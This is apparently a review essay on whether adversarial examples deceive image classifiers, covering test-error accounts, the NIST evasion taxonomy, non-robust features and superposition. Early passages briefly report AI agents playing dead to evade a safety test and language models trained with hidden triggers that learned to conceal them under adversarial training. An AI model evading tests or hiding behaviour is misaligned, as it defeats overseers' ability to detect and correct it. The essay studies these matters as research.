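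This sets a low bar for being deceived. A reward function has less claim to beliefs than LISA-CNN does, so if a system can deceive its reward function, it is hard to see why a person with stickers could not deceive a classifier. The survey covers AI systems as senders and doesn't draw that conclusion. Park and colleagues describe a similar case, in which AI agents learned to play dead during a safety test meant to remove fast-replicating variants. Their definition fits this case most easily if the researchers who trusted the test are the ones who held the false belief.

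"Deception" can mean either fooling an AI system or being deceived by one, which makes some phrases hard to interpret. DARPA's programme title, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception*, refers to systems that attackers cannot fool. Chen, Fang and colleagues call for "deception-resistant AI", meaning honest systems. According to *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026), the European Union's AI Act restricts AI systems that use deceptive techniques to distort behaviour and cause significant harm. That restriction is not aimed at people who fool a classifier by putting stickers on a sign.

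Research on deceptive machines has the same problem. Starace and colleagues describe an earlier review of 18 papers on deceptive algorithms in games. The review found three groups of researchers with no shared vocabulary, and 39 per cent of the papers gave no formal definition of deception.

Remedies with the same name can also have different effects. Starace and colleagues cite Hubinger and others, who trained language models to behave deceptively when a particular trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour. Adversarial training, the most successful defence for image classifiers, failed to remove it and taught the models to hide it better.

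## The case for calling it error or evasion

An engineer can repair a classifier without settling the questions about beliefs, functions and intentions that come up in arguments over whether anyone can deceive it. The third view leaves those questions out. Some of its supporters describe an adversarial example as an ordinary mistake that somebody found by searching. Others, mostly from computer security, describe it as an evasion attack and record what the attacker wanted, knew and could do. Both descriptions can apply even if the classifier has no mind and nobody has done anything wrong.

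### Mistakes found by searching

Classifiers also mislabel images with random noise added. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argue in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) that these mistakes and adversarial examples are the same phenomenon.

Their argument is simplest for a linear classifier, whose errors around a photograph all lie beyond a flat boundary. Suppose the boundary is at distance d, and someone adds noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points at the boundary matters, and that part has standard deviation σ however many pixels there are. The share μ of noisy copies that end up on the wrong side therefore fixes the distance:

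d = −σ·Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. For 1 per cent it is −2.33, so if noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1 per cent of the time, the nearest error is 2.33 × 0.1 = 0.23 away. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a noisy copy typically lies 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54 from the original. This is 24 times as far as the nearest error, because most of the noise points in directions that don't affect the label.

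Deep networks don't have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1 per cent error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, the distance to that error was close to the linear prediction for most images. The nearest adversarial example is therefore about as far away as one should expect, given how often these networks fail in noise.

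One of their illustrations shows a panda. Noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet classifier label it "miniature poodle" 0.1 per cent of the time. The formula predicts that the nearest such error is at a distance of 0.246, and a targeted attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found a much closer error, "indri" (a lemur), at 0.024. By the same formula, a flat boundary that close would make the classifier wrong on about 38 per cent of the noisy copies. Unless the actual error rate is that high, the boundary around this panda is not flat in every direction, and the formula is a good guide to typical images but does not hold for every image.

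Ford and colleagues also use a theorem that holds for boundaries of any shape. If noise with σ = 0.1 causes errors 1 per cent of the time, at least half of the noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, even in the best case, a flat boundary, which keeps errors farthest away. The theorem covers only the noisy copies, so the evidence for the clean photograph they were made from comes from the experiment.

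This account led to a useful test of defences, which is whether they also help in noise. Several published defences that only masked the gradient did no better in noise than an undefended network, while adversarial training on CIFAR-10 helped with both noise and adversarial perturbations. One exception is the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on handwritten digits, which resists small perturbations but does no better in noise. Another is that adversarial training lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from about 85 to 55 per cent on images with the most severe loss of contrast.

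Such mistakes can also happen without an attacker. Ford and colleagues show a noisy picture that a version of Inception v3 labelled "space shuttle" with 99 per cent confidence. After ordinary JPEG compression, which changed the picture in ways people can hardly see, the model labelled it "submarine". Over the whole test set at that noise level, compression cut accuracy from 57 to 10 per cent.

The account takes the error rate in noise as given, so it explains how near the mistakes are but not why the network makes them. It also doesn't explain why networks trained on different images make the same mistakes. Goodfellow had raised a related objection a year earlier, in a dissenting passage of the paper he wrote with Gilmer and colleagues. For a given ε, the fast gradient sign method produces one altered image per photograph. Most undefended networks are very likely to misclassify that image,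 even though random noise has practically no chance of producing it. He argued that, for security, the volume of errors usually matters less than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them and reuse them on other models. Calling an adversarial example an "ordinary mistake" describes the output fairly but leaves out what makes some mistakes useful to an attacker.

### Evasion in the NIST taxonomy

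Security researchers start from the attacker. The current edition of the NIST taxonomy, by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), separates attacks on predictive AI, such as classifiers, from attacks on generative AI. It then sorts the attacks in each group by stage and by the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge.

In the NIST taxonomy, attackers of predictive AI aim to disrupt a service (an availability breakdown), make it give wrong outputs (an integrity violation) or extract private information (a privacy compromise). Adversarial examples fall under integrity violations, as "Evasion" (NISTAML.022) or "Black-box Evasion" (NISTAML.025). They require control of the data that the finished model receives. The taxonomy also includes a grey-box category between white-box and black-box knowledge, where the attacker might know the network's design but not its weights.

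The table applies these headings to three cases from the research and one from a criminal prosecution.

| Case | What the attacker controls | Knowledge of the model | Class | Who would gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda labelled "gibbon" | The network's numerical input | Full | Evasion | Nobody |
| Stickers on a stop sign | The surface of the sign | Full | Evasion | Someone who wants cars to crash |
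| Innocent words added to spam | The message, plus test messages | Labels only | Black-box evasion | A spammer |
| Wigs worn to pass ID.me's face check | The applicant's appearance | Probably very little | Black-box evasion | A benefit fraudster |

The last row is one of the taxonomy's real-world examples. In the second half of 2020, ID.me, which verifies identities for US state agencies, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Federal prosecutors later said that a New Jersey man had used wigs to get fake driving licences verified, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud.

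Vassilev and colleagues are less careful in their introduction, where they write that adversarial perturbations have caused people wearing glasses to be misidentified "in high-security settings". But they cite Sharif and colleagues, who tested their printed frames on photographs of themselves taken in a windowless room.

The taxonomy does not cover ordinary inaccuracy, so it excludes the compressed picture of a space shuttle. Ford and colleagues would count that picture and the panda as the same kind of failure. The two versions of the third view therefore disagree about whether an attacker's presence matters. It matters a great deal to someone deciding what to defend against, because an attacker can make a classifier repeat a rare mistake at will.

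### An attacker who needs a faint change

If the attacker is what defines the attack, a paper about security should be able to name one. Gilmer and colleagues looked for such attackers in 2018 and sorted them by how freely they could choose the input:

- Some must make a change that nobody could detect.
- Some may make any change that preserves the content, like the pirate with the boxing match.
- Some may submit anything that looks real to a person, like someone in disguise walking past a guard.
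- Some may submit anything that carries a payload, like a spammer with an advertisement or the author of a working virus.
- Some may submit anything at all, like a thief trying to unlock a stolen phone.

"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" groups attacks by what the attacker is allowed to do. It found realistic cases for every group except the one in which the attacker receives a random image and may make only changes that people can't notice. Yet more than fifty papers on defences used similar rules, in which the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly.

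The stop sign was perhaps the most common justification for those rules. Gilmer and colleagues reply that someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction could cover the sign with a picture of another one, put a bag over it or knock it down. These methods take no knowledge of machine learning and work in any light and from any distance. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a self-driving car has to cope with missing ones. The other examples they discuss have similar problems. A driver who makes a licence plate unreadable to a traffic camera's software may only send the photograph to a human reviewer, and a clear spray that overexposes the plate would defeat both.

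This is a good reason to doubt that crashes are the main threat from stickers, but stickers can still be useful to an attacker. A missing sign endangers every driver and is obvious to anyone who knows the junction, whereas a stickered sign still stops human drivers and may stay up for weeks. Gilmer and colleagues accept that a less noticeable attack can last longer and be easier to deny, and dispute only that the attacker needs it to be unnoticeable.

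The bag also shows that the classifier may matter little to the attacker. When a bag hides a stop sign, software that finds no stop sign has arguably made no mistake about the image, but the car still drives through the junction. Gilmer and colleagues think that the existence of an easier attack that requires no wrong label suggests research on wrong labels has missed something about the system's security.

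Some attackers don't need to alter an image. In what Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack, the attacker submits ordinary images until the classifier gets one wrong. This would take about 8 tries on average against the robust CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, compared with 21 against its undefended counterpart, which is more accurate on ordinary images. Gilmer and colleagues also attacked the robust network for handwritten digits by changing only the background. The digits remained easy to read, but the network's accuracy fell to zero. When they drew a line across each digit at a random angle, they typically needed six tries to find an error.

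The panda fits the security description worst. Nobody relied on GoogLeNet to tell pandas from gibbons, nobody gained when it failed, and the people who changed the image were studying the network. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), which Goodfellow co-wrote, still describes the demonstration as something "the attacker" does. A year later, in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow compared experiments that use small, capped changes to geneticists' work with fruit flies. He considered them suited to basic research, because the rules are clear and the problem is hard, but not "a current, applied security problem". "Error" therefore describes the panda well, while "evasion" describes it only if researchers count as attackers.

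Later reviews have mostly supported the complaint. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews published cases of supposedly real-world attacks. Some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. In others, academics had attacked a working product, but it was unclear who else would want to. In network security, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats an earlier finding by Apruzzese and others that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade intrusion detection.

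### Rival definitions

Researchers define adversarial examples differently depending on whether they are thinking of errors or of attackers. Gilmer and colleagues took their broad definition, based on the attacker's aim, from OpenAI's 2017 article. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) instead gives a definition that mentions no attacker. It requires that the classifier get an image wrong, and that the image be within a fixed distance of one with the same true label that the classifier gets right. *SoK* (2024), a review of what attackers know, sets no limit on the size of the change but requires that someone crafted the input and that it worked. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026), a study of medical scans, still uses the small-change definition.

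| Definition | Must the change be small? | Must a person still see the right answer? | Must someone intend the mistake? | Must the mistake happen? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No | No | Yes | No |
| NIST glossary | No | No | No | Yes |
| *SoK* | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Mathematical theory of deep learning* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| CT study | Yes | Often | Yes | Yes |

The panda satisfies all five. The space shuttle could satisfy the textbook's definition if the compression changed the image little enough, but it would not satisfy OpenAI's. Goodfellow photographed an apple in a mesh bag, and a leading vision model tagged the picture only as "material". He counts the photograph as an adversarial example, even though he never altered it, because he went out of his way to find a setting that would confuse the model.

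In a 2018 keynote talk, *Is "adversarial examples" an Adversarial Example?*, David Evans, a computer scientist at the University of Virginia, argued against the narrow definition, which limits the size of the change to the input. Any model that divides its inputs into classes has boundaries with inputs just on either side, so every model has adversarial examples in this sense. Evans also considered the limit on the attacker unnatural. He preferred to require that the altered input keep the behaviour that matters. For malicious PDF files, that meant opening each altered file in a virtual machine to check that it still did harm. One simple insertion got 162 of 500 such files past a detector.

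Evans put the Trojan horse in the same table as the PDF files and the image classifiers. The Trojans judged it a gift, but it held an army. His definition covers both cases because it compares a judgement with the facts, regardless of who or what made the judgement. That makes it useful to engineers, but it can't settle whether the classifier, like the Trojans, was deceived.

The requirement that people still see the right answer can be hard to apply. The tape that made a Tesla read 35 as 85 might have misled some drivers too, which would make the sign a doubtful example under the textbook's definition. *SCOOTER* (2025), which covers attacks with no numerical limit on the change, still requires that people see the original class and be unable to perceive the alteration. Goodfellow rejects people as the standard. Human labels may be the best available evidence of what a picture shows, but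 people make mistakes and fall for illusions, and he would like to build systems that are harder to fool than people are.

None of the five definitions requires an intent to harm, although the words "attack" and "adversary" suggest one. Three of them, including OpenAI's, require an intent to cause a mistake, which the researchers who altered the panda image had.

### Who counts as the adversary

In *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020) asked "deceived by whom?" in response to DARPA's announcement that machine learning must be "incapable of being deceived". Security researchers usually call anyone who interferes with a system an attacker. But the person interfering with a face-recognition system may be a protester avoiding the police, or a photographer who alters pictures of a demonstration before posting them so that software cannot identify the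 people. The system can't distinguish a masked protester from a masked bank robber, so a defence against one also works against the other.

Albert and colleagues describe a possible arms race between protesters and the state. Protesters cover their faces, so the state adopts software that recognises partly covered ones. The protesters turn to adversarial clothing and then to spectacles like those of Sharif and colleagues, and the state moves on to iris scans or to recognising people by their walk. Albert and colleagues admit that this may seem far-fetched, and they offer no evidence that it has happened. The narrower point that making a model more robust helps whoever runs it, for good or ill, doesn't depend on this scenario.

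A follow-up paper, *Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021), examined whether researchers take this into account. It reviewed 91 papers on attacks and defences from the 2020 NeurIPS conference, which required a statement of each paper's broader impact. Of the 88 papers with a statement, 62 treated robustness as good in itself, whatever the system was for. Of the same 88, 38 assumed that attackers are bad and defenders good, eight rejected that assumption and 42 took no position.

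The counts don't fully support their conclusion that most of these researchers hold both assumptions. The conclusion holds for the assumption about robustness, but the assumption about attackers appears in only 38 of 88 statements, which is a majority only of those in which authors took a side on attackers. The statements are also weak evidence of anyone's values, since 58 of them mainly restated the paper's own conclusions. They do show that few authors mentioned a case in which the attacker might be in the right.

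"Evasion" is better than "attack" because it implies less about who is in the wrong: people can evade surveillance as well as justice. But the NIST taxonomy defines an integrity violation as interference that makes a system "misperform against its intended objectives", meaning the objectives of whoever built or runs it. A protester in printed spectacles and a fraudster in a wig could therefore have identical entries, with the same goal, capability and knowledge. The entry doesn't settle who has wronged whom, or the separate question of whether either of them has broken hacking law. It also doesn't show why the spectacles work, since it would be the same whether the network had learned something real but fragile about faces or had merely malfunctioned.

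## Does the perturbation plant false evidence or trigger a malfunction?

A forged banknote gets past a shopkeeper because it has marks that usually indicate real money, such as a watermark. A jammed sensor also gives a wrong reading, but the jamming signal contains no false evidence and only stops the sensor from working properly.

If the panda's perturbation added patterns that normally accompany gibbons, the attack was closer to forgery and would fit Artiga and Paternotte's account, under which a deceptive thing copies part of what it passes for. If the perturbation only set off a fault in one network, there is no such resemblance, and calling the attack deception is harder to defend.

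A perturbation that plants false evidence and one that triggers a malfunction could both look like static to a person, so inspecting the perturbation by eye doesn't settle which it is. Some banknotes have ink that shows only under ultraviolet light, and a forger who copied just that ink onto blank paper might fool a machine that checks for nothing else. Photographs could contain similar marks that predict the right label and are easy to copy, but that people can't see.

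### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, call such marks non-robust features. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two labels, y = +1 for cats and y = −1 for dogs, a feature is useful if it tends to have the same sign as the label:

E[y·f(x)] > 0

A feature is robust if, on average, it still points to the right label after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every image. Suppose positive values indicate cats and negative values indicate dogs. One feature averages 0.8 for cats and −0.8 for dogs, another averages 0.3 and −0.3, and the attacker can shift either by 0.5. For cats, the attacker can lower the first average to 0.3, which still indicates a cat, and the second to −0.2, which indicates a dog. The same happens in reverse for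 dogs, so only the first feature is robust. Ordinary training uses both features because both help classify unaltered images.

To find out whether real image collections contain features of the second kind, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment:

1. Train a network on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way.
2. Choose a target label for every training picture. In one version the target is random. In the other it is always the next label on the list, so every cat gets "deer" and every deer gets "dog".
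3. Use PGD to alter each picture until the network gives it the target label. The Euclidean limit was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 2.3 of the 255 levels per pixel value.
4. Relabel each altered picture with its target.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these pictures and labels.
6. Test the new network on ordinary pictures with their correct labels.

To a person, the training set in step 5 looks like a collection of mislabelled photographs. The table gives the share of ordinary test pictures that the new network labelled correctly, for CIFAR-10 and for a version of ImageNet with nine broad labels.

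| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Nine-label ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pictures, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered pictures, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered pictures, next label on the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10 per cent on CIFAR-10. (The ImageNet scores are harder to compare with guessing, because dogs make up 118 of the 203 original labels that the nine groups cover.)

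With random targets, a picture of a cat is as likely to have the label "ship" as "cat", so the visible content is almost no help in predicting the label. Only the perturbation connects the picture to its label. If the perturbation had exploited a quirk of the first network unrelated to anything in ordinary pictures of ships, learning that quirk would not have helped the new network recognise ordinary ships. The new network did recognise them, so perturbations towards "ship" must contain something that ordinary pictures of ships also contain.

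The fixed-target version has lower scores but is the better test, because random targets leave a loophole. Gabriel Goh pointed it out, and the same six researchers explain it in their reply to critics, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019). For example, a robust feature might be 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. Random relabelling removes its connection with the label, but an attack that shifts it by 0.1 towards each new label creates a weak connection again, and a network could learn from that. In the fixed-target version with two labels, every cat is labelled "dog", and the attack only lowers the feature from 1 to 0.9, which still strongly indicates a cat. A network that relied on this feature would learn to label cats as dogs and do worse than guessing on ordinary pictures, so a score of 43.7 per cent must come from more fragile features.

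Eric Wallace objected that the first network, which was trained on correct labels, was passing on what it had learned. Engstrom and colleagues largely agree, but reply that the new network could not have copied the first one's weights, since the experiment also works with networks of different designs. The first network passes on a set of features, which the perturbations must therefore carry.

Ilyas and colleagues also tried the reverse, building a training set meant to contain only robust features. For each picture, they took an unrelated picture and adjusted its pixels until an adversarially trained network responded to both in much the same way. A network trained normally on these adjusted images was 48.2 per cent accurate under a small attack (a Euclidean limit of 0.25), compared with 4.5 per cent for one trained normally on ordinary pictures. So the training data affects a network's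 vulnerability. But adversarial training reached 82.5 per cent under the same attack, so filtering the data recovers only part of the benefit.

Non-robust features would also explain transfer. Networks trained on similar photographs tend to pick up the same fragile patterns, so a change to those patterns misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed version of the relabelled set. The designs that learned most from it were also fooled most often by the first network's adversarial examples.

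### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019) replied with *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, which describes a way to make adversarial examples without these patterns. PGD follows the gradient towards the target label, so it may pick up real features of the target on the way. An attack that turns a dog into an aeroplane might make the picture bluer, for example, because aeroplanes often appear against the sky. To prevent this, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task and had the attack minimise

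L(f, x, target label) + average of L(fᵢ, x, true label)

The first term pushes the attacked network f towards the wrong label. The second keeps the other ten networks, f₁ to f₁₀, on the right label, which discourages any change that would also serve as evidence for the wrong label in those networks.

The table compares this attack with PGD on CIFAR-10, with each pixel value changed by at most 8/255. The last two rows come from a repeat of the relabelling experiment with the "next label" rule.

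| | PGD | Nakkiran's attack |
|---|---|---|
| Fools the attacked network | 99.6% | 98.6% |
| Gets the same wrong label from a newly trained network | 52.1% | 0.8% |
| After retraining: ordinary pictures given the correct label | 23.7% | 2.5% |
| After retraining: ordinary pictures given the next label on the list | 40.4% | 75.9% |

Both attacks nearly always fool the network they target. But a network trained on Nakkiran's examples got no useful information about deer from the perturbations. It learned to call ordinary cats "deer", as a person would if taught from those pictures.

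The PGD column also qualifies the original result, because in this repeat the network followed the visible content more often than the hidden patterns. With a Euclidean limit, it followed the hidden patterns more often, 33.2 per cent to 27.3, which agrees with what Engstrom and colleagues report for their own data. The hidden patterns are real in both cases, but networks do not always follow them more often than the visible content.

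Nakkiran also built a task with no fragile patterns to find. The images are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and a tenth of them have the wrong label. Pixel values range from −1 to 1, and a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. A deep network trained until it had memorised almost all the labels, including the wrong ones, misclassified nearly every test image after a change of 0.01. The same network was robust if training stopped after one pass through the data. Its weakness came from fitting the wrong labels, which is a fault in the ordinary sense.

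Engstrom and colleagues accept both demonstrations. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples rely on useful features, so removing faults from networks would not remove the vulnerability. They add that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer to other networks, and that networks trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, as one would expect if transfer depends on shared features. Their reading of the numbers is fair, and in giving it they concede that a network can have both kinds of weakness at once.

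Nakkiran's complaint about the definition is harder to answer. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile feature that agrees with it on all natural images, so by the formal definition every dataset contains non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge a related gap in their definition, which would count a robust signal mixed with a useless, fragile one as non-robust. The relabelling experiment is better evidence than the definition, because an attack on such a mixture could reverse only the useless part, and a network trained on the results would learn nothing that helped with ordinary pictures.

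### Which kind an ordinary attack finds

Nakkiran had to make a special effort to avoid useful features, which leaves open how often an ordinary attack uses them. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, measured this with four extra copies of each network, trained from different random starts. If the perturbation greatly changes the copies' responses to the picture, it has probably changed features that all of them learned. If their responses barely change, the attack has probably exploited a weakness specific to one network, which they call an adversarial bug.

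On CIFAR-10 and a dataset of house-number images, many of the smallest successful perturbations were bugs, while most of the larger ones used features. This would help explain why the minimal perturbations of Szegedy and colleagues transferred so poorly.

The two kinds also behave differently when the picture changes. When Crawford and colleagues randomly flipped, cropped, slightly rotated and recoloured their adversarial examples, those made with ordinary PGD kept the target label 95.1 per cent of the time, while those made with Nakkiran's method went back to the original label 85.7 per cent of the time. A training method that makes the loss less sensitive to small changes in the weights protected networks against bugs in particular, which is further evidence that the distinction is real. It is probably one of degree, though, since Crawford and colleagues think the two kinds lie on a continuous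 spectrum. Their measure also assumes that networks with different random starts learn similar features, which will not hold for every design.

Fragile features can cause mistakes with no attacker present. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of unaltered test images on which robust networks do better than ordinary ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features in the images. Nobody forged the misleading patterns in these images, which occur by chance.

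### Patterns that come from the instrument

A pattern can predict the right label without belonging to the thing in the picture. The philosopher Cameron Buckner makes this point in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) and argues that the debate had wrongly treated signal and noise as the only options. Some non-robust features may be artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise when an instrument processes a certain kind of input.

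Lens flare is a familiar example. It indicates where a bright light is and roughly how strong, but its shape depends on the lens, and nothing in the scene had that shape. Buckner also describes a cyclist for whom sunlight flickering through the trees of a forest in Germany reliably set off a migraine aura, a jagged shimmering arc across the field of view. The aura was a perfect sign that the cyclist was in the forest, but it was not a feature of the forest.

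Signal processing offers a closer parallel to a network. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots by about 9 per cent of the jump, and adding more waves makes the overshoot narrower but doesn't remove it. The overshoot reliably marks where the jump is but misrepresents the signal's height. A network's layers could produce something similar when they process pictures of gibbons.

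Buckner claims only that researchers cannot yet rule out that non-robust features are artefacts. Researchers could also make the opposite mistake and dismiss real features as artefacts because people cannot see them. Many birds, for example, have a fourth type of colour receptor and see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dark to people. One test Buckner proposes is to study the same data with very different methods, since an artefact of one method should not appear in the others.

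Existing results are mixed. The same patterns affect networks of different designs, which suggests that they aren't an artefact of any one design. But Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, found that non-robust features were of little use to networks that learn without labels, for example by filling in hidden parts of a picture. They conclude that the features are shortcuts specific to training with labels. Another possible explanation is that filling in a picture doesn't require patterns that are mainly useful for telling labels apart.

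The comparison with forgery can hold even if the features are artefacts. Someone who paints a lens flare into a photograph to suggest a lamp just out of view plants false evidence of a lamp. Viewers take the flare as a sign of a lamp because real lamps cause flares, even though the flare's shape comes from the lens. The forger has copied a lamp's usual effect on a camera rather than the lamp itself. If non-robust features are artefacts, a perturbation towards "gibbon" likewise copies the usual effect of gibbons on a network.

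### Six labels in two dimensions

A more recent explanation concerns how networks store features. Each layer represents an image as a fixed-length list of numbers, and the length of the list is the layer's number of dimensions. Networks often have more features to represent than dimensions. ResNet-18, a widely used classifier, scores 1,000 ImageNet labels from 512 numbers. A network can fit in the extra features by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, because activating one feature also partly activates the features whose directions overlap with it.

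In a hypothetical network, six labels share two dimensions, with their directions spaced 60 degrees apart. The input supplies some amount of evidence for each label. The network represents that evidence as an arrow in the label's direction, with length equal to the amount, and adds the six arrows. A label's score is how far the combined arrow extends in that label's direction. The true label is the one with the most evidence.

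| Label | Direction | Evidence | Score | Change | New evidence | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0° | 60 | 40 | −6 | 54 | 28 |
| Dog | 60° | 20 | 20 | +6 | 26 | 32 |
| Horse | 120° | 20 | −20 | +6 | 26 | 4 |
| Ship | 180° | 20 | −40 | +6 | 26 | −28 |
| Truck | 240° | 20 | −20 | −6 | 14 | −32 |
| Frog | 300° | 20 | 20 | −6 | 14 | −4 |

After the attack, the evidence for "cat" is still more than twice that for any other label, but "dog" has the highest score. The attack moved the gap between the two scores by 24 points. Only 6 of those come from changes to the evidence for cat and dog. The other 18 come from changes to the evidence for horse, ship, truck and frog, whose directions overlap with the line from cat to dog. With six dimensions, each label could have a direction at right angles to all the others, and the scores would equal the evidence. To make "dog" score highest,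 the attacker would then have to make the evidence for dog exceed the evidence for cat, which would also change the true label.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) ran experiments on small networks of this type in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. The perturbations that PGD found pointed in almost the same direction as the most damaging one predicted from the geometry, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 means the same direction, and random directions scored 0). When the networks had as many dimensions as labels, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

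Whether an attack transferred from one network to another depended on how similarly the two had arranged their features. When the features in the training data occurred independently, each network learned a different arrangement and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When certain features regularly occurred together, the networks learned nearly the same arrangement and 98 per cent transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained vision transformers on ordinary image collections, with a narrow layer just before the labels. They tested whether the overlaps between label directions predicted an attack's effect on the labels it did not target. For CIFAR-10, which has ten labels, the correlation was 0.89 when the narrow layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional layer is not realistic, since it cut accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.3 to 58.7 per cent. But the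 correlation also rose, from 0.14 to 0.79, in a network without a narrow layer when strong weight penalties led it to use fewer of its dimensions.

These results show that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but, as Stevinson and colleagues acknowledge, not that it is necessary. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) note in the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the vision transformers were about equally easy to attack at every width. Widening the last layer removed the predicted pattern but not the vulnerability, although features may still have overlapped in earlier layers.

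Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, and suggest that superposition may be the main cause. In their small networks, which had 100 features and 20 dimensions, vulnerability rose with the number of features stored per dimension, and adversarial training lowered both. They could not measure superposition directly in ResNet-18, so they trained a second network to rebuild each layer's activity from a few features at a time. The rebuilt activity was more accurate for robust networks, which they take as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD examples activated 2.8 times as many of these features as ordinary pictures did.

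Shi and colleagues consider this indirect evidence weak. They cite a study by Bereska and others in which the number of features, counted differently, sometimes rose as networks became more robust. They think it is still unclear how common the mechanism is in ordinary deep networks.

### Whether both can be true

On the superposition account, perturbations can contain real evidence for the target label, even though most of the change in the invented example has nothing to do with dogs and so seems to suggest a malfunction. Suppose the attacker changes each label's evidence in proportion to its effect on the gap, and repeats the attack on "dog" from each of the other five labels. The changes to unrelated labels then partly cancel, so on average the evidence for dog rises more than any other, and a new network trained on these perturbations would learn from real signs of a dog. Gorton and Lewis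 explain the relabelling result in a similar way. They propose that perturbations combine many useful features that interfere with one another, but they did not test this.

The two accounts also cover different things, since Ilyas and colleagues describe which patterns in the data predict a label, and the superposition account describes how a network stores them. Stevinson and colleagues point out that the same pattern could be robust in a network that gives it a separate direction and fragile in one that doesn't. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects the two accounts by reporting that small networks dropped more features under adversarial training, mainly those that interfered most with others.

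Forgery therefore describes transferable attacks well. An attacker who builds an example on a substitute model and uses it against a secret one relies on patterns that both models have learned. The words that Lowd and Meek added to spam are a clearer case of forgery, since the filters counted them as signs of legitimate mail. Malfunction better describes Nakkiran's examples, the black and white squares, and many of the smallest perturbations that work on only one network.

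Showing that a perturbation is a forgery in this sense does not show that it deceives the network. A copied key has the same shape as the original, but few people would say it deceives the lock. The relabelling evidence supports the claim that some perturbations resemble genuine features to a network, but it does not establish whether the network believes anything as a result.

It is hard to tell whether the two standard examples plant false evidence or trigger a malfunction. The panda's perturbation was extremely small, which on CIFAR-10 would make a bug more likely, but GoogLeNet takes far more pixels, and small changes to them can add up to more. The stickers on the stop sign kept working as the distance and angle changed, as feature-based examples tend to, but Evtimov and colleagues had designed them to do that on one particular classifier, so this is little evidence of which kind they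 are. A more direct test would be to train a new network on stickered stop signs labelled "Speed Limit 45" and test it on real speed limit signs.

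## Do the same images mislead people?

A perturbation that adds real evidence for the wrong label might also mislead people. If it did, the attack would resemble an optical illusion, and the classifier's mistake would look like a failure of perception that people share rather than one peculiar to the machine. Goodfellow argued in his KDnuggets article that people don't share it. Adversarial examples transfer from one model to another, he wrote, so if our brains made the same kind of mistakes, these images "would be optical illusions for us", and he thought it clear that they are not.

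The panda example can't show whether the same images mislead people if, as Goodfellow says, its two published pictures are identical. Researchers have since tested people with larger changes. In some of these tests, people could guess which wrong label a machine gave. In others, a perturbation slightly swayed people's choices, and in a few it could make them name the wrong object. These findings are easy to confuse. For example, MIT Technology Review's *human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018) reported on an experiment in which people made somewhat more mistakes than usual about pictures they saw for less than a tenth of a second.

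### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers about some pictures and asked them to guess the answers. The pictures in the first experiments were 48 patterns that a program had evolved until AlexNet confidently labelled them as familiar objects, such as "bagel" for a round golden blob. People chose between AlexNet's label and one taken at random from another pattern, and picked AlexNet's 74 per cent of the time.

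Other experiments offered more labels or used other attacks. The table gives average agreement with the machine, which Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers calculated from the same data in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020).

| Pictures | Labels offered | Chance | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | The machine's and a random one | 50% | 74.2% |
| Evolved patterns | The machine's first and second choices | 50% | 61.6% |
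| Evolved patterns, with the question "What is this?" | 48 | 2.1% | 10.0% |
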